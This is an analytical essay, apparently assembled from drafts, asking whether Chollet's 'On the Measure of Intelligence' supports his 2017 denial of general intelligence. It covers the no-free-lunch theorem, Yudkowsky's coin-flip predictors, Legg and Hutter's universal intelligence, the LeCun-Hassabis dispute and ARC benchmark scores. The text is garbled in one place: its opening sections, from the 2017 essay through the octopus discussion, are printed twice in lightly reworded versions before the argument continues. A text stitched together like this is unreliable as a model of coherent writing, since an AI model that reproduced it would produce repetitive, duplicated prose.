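# Does Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" support his denial of general intelligence?

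## The 2017 essay and its argument from the no-free-lunch theorem

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural network library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which he later retitled "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill at new tasks a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The paper also introduces the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test made of grid puzzles, each with a few worked examples. Chollet denies in the essay that general intelligence exists, but in the paper he proposes a way to measure a human-like form of it, so it is not obvious that the paper supports the essay.

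Chollet's essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, argues against an idea of the British mathematician I. J. Good. It opens with Good's 1965 statement of the idea, which is reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the essay. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Human intelligence would soon be "left far behind" in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

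### The argument

In Chollet's description of the modern version of the story, engineers build a "seed AI" whose general problem-solving ability slightly exceeds a human's, and that machine starts the loop of improvement. He replies that nothing has general problem-solving ability. If he is right, the seed AI cannot exist and the loop never starts. He also argues from environment, human genius and the slow pace of science, but this argument comes early in the essay and he states it most confidently. Chollet's summary of the essay, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins with the claim that intelligence is "situational".

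The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published an answer by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay passage by passage. In those quotations the reasoning goes like this:

1. No problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. (This is the no-free-lunch theorem.)
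2. A general intelligence would be a problem-solving algorithm that does outperform chance across all possible problems.
3. So there is no general intelligence.

Chollet does not state the middle step, and the conclusion does not follow from the theorem without it. He nevertheless presents the conclusion as something "we know" for a fact. He then infers that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it makes sense only with respect to a specific problem.

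He also argues on empirical grounds that every intelligent system we know of is specialised. A Go program plays Go, an image classifier sorts pictures into its 10,000 categories, an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. He imagines putting a newly made human brain into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, and doubts that it would learn to use its eight legs or live more than a few days. Human brains come with built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head, and he thinks they need those expectations to gain control of a body at all.

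### What the theorem proves

David Wolpert published the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. The version for learning concerns a finite set of inputs, each with a yes/no label. An algorithm receives the labels of some inputs and predicts the rest. Its average error on the rest, with every possible labelling weighted equally, is exactly 1/2. This is true of every algorithm, including one that ignores the data.

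*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short counting proof of the theorem. If there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit what it has seen. For any unseen input and any label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those labellings give that input that label, so whatever the learner guesses is right in 1/k of them. Wolpert and William Macready proved a parallel result for search, where the task is to find the best option rather than to predict a label.

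Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate this with a breakfast example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Each of these features has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Suppose this person has tried six kinds and all were bad. Each of the remaining two could be tasty or bad, so there are four possible outcomes.

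| The two untried bowls | Equal odds | Patterned odds | Correct guesses if you predict "both bad" | Correct guesses if you predict "both tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad (the pattern continues) | 0.25 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Bad, then tasty | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tasty, then bad | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasty | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

With equal odds, predicting "both bad", "both tasty" or either mixed outcome earns an average of one correct guess out of two, which is a simple example of the theorem. With the patterned odds, "both bad" averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6 correct guesses, "both tasty" averages 0.4, and the mixed predictions stay at 1. The predictions no longer tie because the endings are no longer equally likely.

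Equal weights are a strong assumption, not a neutral starting point. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, they amount to supposing that however many bowls you have tried, you have learned nothing about the next one. Anyone who assumes this has assumed that learning is impossible, so all learners come out equal. The theorem's discoverer, Wolpert (2020), writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that nobody should read the theorems as advocating equal weights, which he uses as a tool for proving other things.

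### Aaronson's and Yudkowsky's objections

In his blog post *Quickies*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he was "profoundly annoyed" by the essay. He described the theorem as the trivial fact that you can't outperform brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, and wrote that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found "some valuable critiques" in the essay, but thought Chollet came nowhere near meeting computer science's standard for showing that something is impossible. He considered Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the near-certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the other side.

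A trivial theorem can still refute a claim, so Aaronson's objection depends on the words "random instances". Yudkowsky explains what they mean by comparing four predictors of coin flips.

The crudest predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. This is the best possible estimate for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but for any other coin it stays wrong no matter how many flips follow.

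The next method is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips, and it gives tails a probability of 1/6 after four heads and no tails. On the 73% coin it roughly matches the fixed guess within a couple of hundred flips, and it does just as well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

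A human can apply Laplace's rule and also notice order. For the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads settles near one-third for every flip, but a person sees the repeating pattern and soon predicts each flip with near certainty.

Solomonoff induction is at the top. It is an idealised method that weights every computer program that could have produced the data, giving exponentially more weight to shorter programs. It learns any sequence that has a program much shorter than the data observed so far. No real computer can run it, so it serves as a theoretical limit.

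These four predictors tie when averaged over all possible sequences with equal weight. But each does well in more of the structured environments our world tends to produce than the one before it, and Yudkowsky thinks it perverse not to call that an increase in generality. He concedes that a predictor can give more probability to some sequences only by giving less to others. The loss is small, though. If a thousand coin flips come out 500 heads and 500 tails, Laplace's rule gives that exact sequence a probability about 25 times lower than constant fifty-fifty guessing does. If they come out 730 to 270, it gives the sequence a probability more than 10⁴⁶ times higher.

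The argument fails because it assumes, without saying so, that a general intelligence must beat chance across all possible problems. The people Chollet was arguing against had not claimed that it would. Good's machine has to surpass humans at human intellectual activities, and predicting patternless noise isn't one of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already given a formal definition of general intelligence that avoids the uniform average. They score an agent in every computable environment and weight each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can compute K in general, and the weights depend somewhat on the choice of programming language, but the definition shows that "general" already had a precise meaning that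 the theorem does not rule out. In the 2019 paper, Chollet himself distinguishes the theorem's "every possible problem" from the tasks that matter in our universe.

Yudkowsky treats the octopus the same way. He agrees that humans solve a particular class of problems, but he thinks the class is very broad. People have walked on the Moon, though natural selection never prepared them for it, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for learning from experience to keep working there. The part of the brain that controls movement might be as rigid as the fixed 0.73 guess, or it might be like a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner also begins at 0.73, but after a thousand flips with only 70 heads, its estimate is down to 0.13 and still falling. Nobody has done the transplant, so we don't know which is right. Yudkowsky doubts that it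 matters much, since people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. I think the example shows less than Chollet wants anyway, because it tests control of a body, and a creature can be clumsy in a strange body and still be good at learning most other things.

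## The 2017 essay and its argument from the no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural network library Keras, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which he later retitled "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill at new tasks a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The paper also introduces the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test made of grid puzzles, each with a few worked examples. Chollet denies in the essay that general intelligence exists, but in the paper he proposes a way to measure a human-like form of it, so the paper does not obviously support the essay.

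*The implausibility of intelligence explosion* argues against an idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good. It opens with Good's 1965 statement of the idea, which is included in the Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the essay. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

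### The argument

In the modern version of the story, as Chollet describes it, engineers build a "seed AI" whose general problem-solving ability slightly exceeds a human's, and that machine starts the loop of improvement. He replies that nothing has general problem-solving ability. If he is right, the seed AI cannot exist and the loop never starts. Chollet also argues from environment, human genius and the slow pace of science, but the denial of general intelligence comes first in his own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

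The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published an answer by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay passage by passage. In those quotations the reasoning goes like this:

1. No problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. (This is the no-free-lunch theorem.)
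2. A general intelligence would be a problem-solving algorithm that does outperform chance across all possible problems.
3. So there is no general intelligence.

Chollet omits the middle step, without which the conclusion does not follow from the theorem. He says "we know" the conclusion for a fact, and then infers that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it makes sense only with respect to a specific problem.

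Chollet also argues empirically that every intelligent system we know of is specialised. A Go program plays Go, an image classifier sorts pictures into its 10,000 categories, an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. He imagines putting a newly made human brain into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, and doubts that it would learn to use its eight legs or survive more than a few days. Human brains come with built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head, and he argues that they couldn't learn to control a body without these expectations.

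### What the theorem proves

David Wolpert published the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. The version for learning concerns a finite set of inputs, each with a yes/no label. An algorithm sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the rest. If every possible labelling of the unseen inputs gets equal weight, the average error on those inputs is exactly 1/2 for every algorithm, including one that ignores the data.

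*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the theorem in a few lines by counting. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit what it has seen. Each possible label for an unseen input appears in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those labellings, so any guess is right in 1/k of them. Wolpert and William Macready proved a parallel result for search, where the task is to find the best option rather than to predict a label.

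*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with a breakfast example. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Each of these has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Suppose this person has tried six kinds and all were bad. Each of the other two could be tasty or bad, so there are four possible outcomes.

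| The two untried bowls | Equal odds | Patterned odds | Correct guesses if you predict "both bad" | Correct guesses if you predict "both tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad (the pattern continues) | 0.25 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Bad, then tasty | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tasty, then bad | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasty | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

With equal odds, all four predictions ("both bad", "both tasty" and the two mixed ones) average one correct guess out of two, which is a small example of the theorem. With the patterned odds, "both bad" averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6 correct guesses, "both tasty" averages 0.4, and the mixed predictions still average 1. Changing only the odds of each ending makes some predictions better than others.

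Equal weights are a strong assumption, though they may look neutral. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that they amount to supposing that however many bowls you have tried, you have learned nothing about the next one. This assumes that learning is impossible, so all learners come out equal. Wolpert, who discovered the theorem, writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution over problems (that is, equal weights). He uses that distribution as a tool for proving other things.

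### Aaronson's and Yudkowsky's objections

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his blog post *Quickies*, described the theorem as the trivial result that you can't outperform brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. He wrote that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found "some valuable critiques" in the essay, but thought Chollet came nowhere near meeting computer science's standard for showing that something is impossible. He considered Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty in the opposite view.

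A trivial theorem can still refute a claim, so Aaronson's objection depends mainly on the words "random instances". Yudkowsky explains what they mean by comparing four predictors of coin flips.

The crudest predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. That is the best possible prediction for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but for any other coin it stays wrong however many times the coin is flipped.

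Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. Before any flips, that is 1/2. After four heads and no tails, the probability of tails is 1/6. On the 73% coin, the rule roughly matches the fixed guess within a couple of hundred flips, and it works just as well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

A human can learn frequencies too, but also notices order. If a sequence keeps repeating HTT, as in HTTHTTHTTHTT, the estimate from Laplace's rule approaches a one-third chance of heads at every flip, while a person sees the pattern and soon predicts each flip with near certainty.

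Solomonoff induction is at the top. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. It learns any sequence that has a program much shorter than the data observed so far. No real computer can run it, so it serves as a theoretical limit.

None of these predictors can beat fifty-fifty guessing on average when all possible sequences are weighted equally. But each does well in more of the structured environments that our world tends to produce than the one before it, and Yudkowsky thinks it perverse not to call that an increase in generality. He concedes that the gains come with losses, since any probability a predictor gives to one sequence it must take from others. The losses are small, though. If a thousand flips come out 500 heads and 500 tails, Laplace's rule gives that exact sequence a probability about 25 times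 lower than constant fifty-fifty guessing does. If the flips come out 730 to 270, it gives the sequence a probability more than 10⁴⁶ times higher.

The argument therefore fails at its unstated premise, that a general intelligence must beat chance across all possible problems. Good's machine has to surpass humans at human intellectual activities, and predicting patternless noise isn't one of them. Ten years before the essay, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave a formal definition of machine intelligence that avoids the uniform average. They score an agent in every computable environment and weight each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can compute K in general, and the weights depend somewhat on the choice of programming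 language, but the definition still gives "general" a precise meaning that the theorem doesn't rule out. In the 2019 paper, Chollet himself distinguishes the theorem's "every possible problem" from the tasks that matter in our universe.

Yudkowsky treats the octopus the same way. He agrees that humans solve a particular class of problems, but says the class is very broad. Natural selection never prepared people for the Moon, yet they have walked on it, because it is enough like the Earth for learning from experience to keep working there. The part of the brain that controls movement might be as rigid as the fixed 0.73 guess, or it might be like a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner also begins at 0.73, but evidence can change its estimate. After a thousand flips with only 70 heads, the estimate is down to 0.13 and still falling. Nobody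 has transplanted a human brain into an octopus, so the question remains open. The answer may not matter much, because the thought experiment tests control of a body, and Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

### Does one kind of structure run through different problems?

A better argument for Chollet's side is that, even if the world has patterns, each domain may have its own and so still need its own specialised algorithm. This is an empirical question, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) addressed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by examining how far data can be compressed. Among bit strings drawn uniformly at random, at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. In contrast, the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels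 of many real datasets well below their raw size.

They then took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them into the shape of images, and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables have no spatial layout for a vision network to exploit, but the networks still generalised, and the team proved bounds on their error that accounted for most of the performance. The team's explanation is that the networks have a broad bias towards simple patterns, and that real data from very different sources tend to be simple in a similar way. This is good evidence against the claim that each domain needs its own algorithm. The evidence is limited because people chose to collect these datasets, so they come from the part of problem space that people care about.

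The dispute continued after the essay. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing "general" with "universal". The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain, like an idealised computer, could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

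LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that actual people have finite memory, time and attention, and so handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a fair answer to Hassabis, since what a brain could do with unlimited time tells us little about the brains we have. But if the possible problems are all possible functions, each counted once, then nearly all of them are noise, and the reply relies on the same equal weighting that made the original argument fail. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves next to nothing for each. That would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but where they share structure, effort spent on one also helps with others.

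### What a defender can keep

The objections to Chollet all depend on the fact that our world has patterns of a kind we can find. The theorem still counts against anyone who hopes to do without such facts. In the oatmeal case, if the 0.7 probability moves from "both bad" to "both tasty", the person who expects the pattern to continue drops from 1.6 correct guesses on average to 0.4. Wolpert insists that saying real problems are not uniformly distributed does not by itself justify a particular algorithm. Someone also has to argue that real problems tend to be ones on which that algorithm does well.

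Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that, even without assuming equal weights, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. No learner is universal, and each one needs an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others.

Experience cannot supply the first such leaning either. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0, but 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers. Natural selection alone would not teach us to prefer the obvious guess. If each creature in a population is born with one fixed function, the first generation contains every function equally, and only those that answer correctly survive each day, then the survivors of three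 days do no better than chance on the fourth. The same counting argument applies to learning how to learn.

Their own solution is a version of Solomonoff induction that favours programs that are short given everything the learner already has access to. They prove that a rival can outpredict it only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This guarantee is strong, but the method still starts from a preference for short programs, so even the top of Yudkowsky's ladder depends on an assumption about the world.

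A defender of the essay can therefore still claim that intelligence is always relative to some range of problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states formally that any claim of general learning presupposes a structured distribution of tasks. But the defender can no longer call that range "specific". It can be as wide as everything in our universe with a pattern short enough to discover, and a system that did well across it would be general in any sense that mattered to Good. To rule that out, Chollet would need a result showing that broad generalisation is very hard even in a world with as much structure as ours. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the possibility of such a theorem, but the no-free-lunch results do not provide it.

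## What the 2019 paper says about general intelligence

In his 2019 paper, Chollet no longer uses the no-free-lunch theorem to prove that general intelligence can't exist. He still cites it and concludes that an algorithm has to suit its target problems to do better than chance. But he adds that "every possible problem" in the theorem means a uniform distribution over problems, and that the tasks that matter in our universe don't follow one. Our universe is a specialised environment because it has particular laws of physics. Aaronson and Yudkowsky had made more or less the same point to him two years earlier, though he doesn't mention the essay when he concedes it.

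He now takes the theorem to mean that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about it. Some of our assumptions are innate. Chollet calls these priors, meaning information a system holds before it starts to learn. In the essay, he treated the brain's built-in expectations as evidence that humans are specialised, but in the paper he says innate priors are why people can pick up new skills so quickly.

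Chollet also sorts the priors into kinds, which undercuts the octopus thought experiment. One kind is the reflexes that help a baby control its body, such as the grasp reflex. He sets these aside as too specific to matter for human-like AI, unless someone wants to build an artificial human body. He cares much more about our assumptions on how to learn and our basic knowledge of objects, agents, numbers and space. A human brain in an octopus's body would mostly lack the right reflexes, which are the kind of prior he sets aside.

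### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A program may cope with something it has never seen only because its programmer had seen it and planned for it. He therefore wants to know whether a situation is new to the developer as well as to the system, and he calls success in that case "developer-aware" generalisation. He then describes a scale:

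- A noughts-and-crosses program that searches every line of play doesn't generalise at all, because nothing in the game is uncertain.
- Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new examples of a familiar task. An image classifier that has trained on many photos of cats and dogs can label new ones.
- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers didn't foresee. A household robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system did.
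- Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks, in many domains, that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. Humans, and possibly some other species, were his only examples.

"On the Measure of Intelligence" uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks that fit within human experience. "Universality" would extend this to any task that could practically be tackled in our universe, which is still narrower than the theorem's "every possible problem". The essay argued, in effect, that nothing is general because nothing can handle every possible problem. That inference fails under the paper's definitions, because a system can have generality without universality.

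People do very well on this scale. Chollet points out that they adapt to novel situations after little experience, and that people today handle situations that no human met during our evolution. If we treat evolution as the developer, handling those situations is developer-aware generalisation, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about walking on the Moon.

### Physical fitness and human limits

Without the theorem, Chollet needs another reason to deny that human intelligence is universal, so he compares it to physical fitness. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor behind these correlations g, for general intelligence. Chollet expects that tests of running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws would show the same pattern, which would give us a physical g factor. Nobody would infer from this that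 a very fit person can handle any physical task, including surviving on Venus. Intelligence tests also include only tasks that humans can do, so g is not evidence about tasks that no human can do.

This is a good argument against treating g as evidence of universality, but Chollet goes further and claims that the mind follows "strictly the same pattern" as the body. He thinks evolution shaped both for a small set of environments while favouring adaptability, so people can climb Everest and solve linear algebra problems even though their bodies and minds are still highly specialised.

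One weakness of the analogy with physical fitness is that people can extend their abilities with tools. They reached the sea floor and the Moon by designing submarines and spacecraft, not by being fit, and they have extended their thinking in a similar way with writing and computers. Chollet accepts in a footnote that groups of people working over time, or individuals with external tools, are more general than a person alone and may solve problems that a lone person can't. But he calls the increase "incremental" and says it still falls fundamentally short of universality. He gives no measurement to support "incremental", which matters because people who expect an intelligence explosion think such gains could build on one another.

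Chollet gives concrete examples of human limits. People plan poorly beyond a few years, and they can't hold enough in working memory to multiply ten-digit numbers. They are excellent at navigation and shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three and effectively helpless in four. The best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. With only a few points on a flat map, people quickly find routes close to the shortest possible. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet thinks people do well on problems that resemble tasks our ancestors faced, such as navigation.

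These examples show that humans aren't universal, but they don't show that a much broader learner is impossible, and some suggest that one is possible. A cheap calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers, a one-line rule beats people at finding the longest route, and software can treat a fourth dimension as one more column of coordinates. The examples would count against a broader learner if gaining one of these abilities meant losing others, but Chollet offers no evidence of such a trade-off.

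Chollet also compares the two kinds of limit by size. He writes that human bodies are unfit for almost all of the universe by volume, and that the human intellect isn't adapted to "the large majority of conceivable tasks". Volume measures physical space, but there is no agreed way to measure a space of tasks. Giving every conceivable task equal weight would bring back the uniform distribution he has just set aside. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any method of sorting and weighting all possible goals and environments is arbitrary. If they are right, it isn't clear what "the large majority" means here.

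### What changed between the essay and the paper

In the essay, Chollet said there is no such thing as general intelligence, but in the paper he calls it a spectrum. Where a system falls on it depends on its scope (the range of tasks over which we measure it), how efficiently it turns priors and experience into new skills, and how much generalisation those tasks demand. In a concession that matters a great deal for the essay, he says we may one day build systems that generalise better than humans over the same tasks, since he sees no prior reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. We may also build systems with a broader scope. He writes that either kind would have intelligence beyond that of humans.

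A machine with human scope and somewhat greater efficiency could serve as the seed AI that the essay's argument was supposed to rule out. It would also meet Good's requirement of outdoing people at intellectual work. "On the Measure of Intelligence" gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible to build, though whether it would set off an intelligence explosion is a separate question.

So Chollet has in effect retracted the proof based on the theorem. He has also dropped the claim that intelligence makes sense only with respect to a specific problem, since the whole range of human experience is too broad to be one.

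Chollet has kept the view that there is no universal or absolute intelligence. He argues that if the brain ran a universal algorithm of intelligence, AI would be a problem with one solution, and reverse-engineering the brain might be the fastest way to find it. He thinks that AI is open-ended instead, and that anyone who wants to build broad abilities has to choose a target scope first.

Part of the difference is only in wording. In both works, Chollet thinks evolution set bounds on human abilities. He concludes in the essay that humans aren't general, but says in the paper that they are general "in a limited sense".

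Chollet's commitment to a chosen scope also leads him to disagree with Legg and Hutter, whose universal measure covers every computable environment. He objects to putting all intelligence on a single absolute scale, and argues that human-relevant tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. That is a reason to prefer one measure over another, but not to doubt that very different or much broader minds could exist. Chollet explicitly says he doesn't doubt this, and Legg and Hutter's scale allows for such minds.

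### Are humans general?

Others have since revived the essay's position. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. They accuse their opponents of arguing in a circle by defining generality in human terms and then using humans as the model of it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that aren't particularly hard to write can beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They also call Chollet's phrase about generality "in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms.

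Intelligence can be general and still have limits, just as a doctor can be a general practitioner without being able to treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people have an "incredible ability to adapt", though only within the range of tasks that we evolved to address. People learn medicine, plumbing and advanced mathematics, so if that range includes all three, it must be very wide.

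Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the same word:

| Source | What "general" requires | Are humans general? |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet's 2017 essay | Beating chance across every possible problem | No |
| Chollet's 2019 paper | Handling new tasks across human experience | Yes, in a limited sense |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Being able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data | Yes |
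| Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026 | Adapting to any task, with real limits on time, memory and attention | No |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026 | Achieving a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments | To some degree |

Hassabis wanted to distinguish "general" from "universal", but he still applies "general" to far more than Chollet does. Of the definitions of "general" in the table, only Chollet's from 2017 relies on the theorem's "every possible problem".

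Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They say this is closest to Chollet's definition, except that they reject the word "general" and the human benchmark. Such a system would do at least as much as Good required of his ultraintelligent machine. People can therefore agree with the essay that nothing is general and still expect the machine that the essay was meant to rule out. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one system should do everything, because a system specialized in protein folding will probably beat one that also has to do laundry, but the less specialized system can still be better than every human.

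Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that generality comes in degrees, but they think it varies along a huge number of dimensions at once. Someone could combine a system's abilities into a single intelligence score, such as 3.56, but another equally plausible formula would give a very different number. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy.

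This is a better objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion than the theorem was. Saying that intelligence grows exponentially requires a single quantity to measure, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a non-arbitrary one. But the loop Good described depends mainly on machines getting better at designing machines, and a system could be very good at that while being bad at many other things.

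### ARC and its scores

Chollet created ARC to put his definition into practice. It has 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of which he kept private. Each task gives about three examples of an input grid and the matching output grid, in up to ten colours. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the correct output for a new input, with three attempts and no credit for a partly correct grid. In one task, a diagonal line has to rebound when it hits a red obstacle.

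Chollet lists the priors that the ARC tasks assume: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, and some elementary arithmetic and geometry. The tasks involve no language, so having read a lot shouldn't help a test-taker much. Chollet says he designed ARC to measure broad generalisation, one level below what he calls generality. He does speculate that a human-level ARC solver would have a scope close to that of human cognition, but warns that this could prove as wrong as earlier hopes that chess programs would lead to broad abilities.

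Two harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but needs longer chains of reasoning, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports a score above 96% on the first version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) cover the winning entry in this year's competition on ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for ARC-AGI-3 and was published by ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

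| Version | Earlier score | Newest scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% (2024 competition) | Above 96% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% (2025 competition) | 91.25% (2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 12.58% (2025 preview games) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up); 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, adapted set-up); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted set-up) |

For comparison, Vahdati and colleagues put the average individual's score on ARC-AGI-2 at 60%, although expert panels solve every task.

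High scores don't necessarily mean high intelligence in Chollet's sense, because he thinks developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Some of the early progress on ARC fits that concern. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a task on ARC-AGI-1, according to Vahdati and colleagues, and the team that won the 2025 competition, with a score of only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, relied on hundreds of thousands of artificially generated examples. But a year after o3, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $12 a task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task because ARC Prize treats efficiency as part of intelligence.

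The Astra results are harder to dismiss as the product of heavy spending. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because the model finished games in fewer moves. ARC Prize also found that it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Players gain experience of an unfamiliar game by making moves, so this comparison comes fairly close to measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, although it leaves out everything the model learned in training. The standard set-up lets the model keep only notes between requests, while the adapted set-up preserves its internal reasoning. Much of the gap between 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one therefore seems to come from lost memory rather than an inability to learn the games.

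There is also evidence on the other side from *PotARCin*, in which Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models that solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles can use the underlying rules in other ways. The models had to write each rule as a program, judge whether examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from output to input. Five models solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new handmade tasks, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

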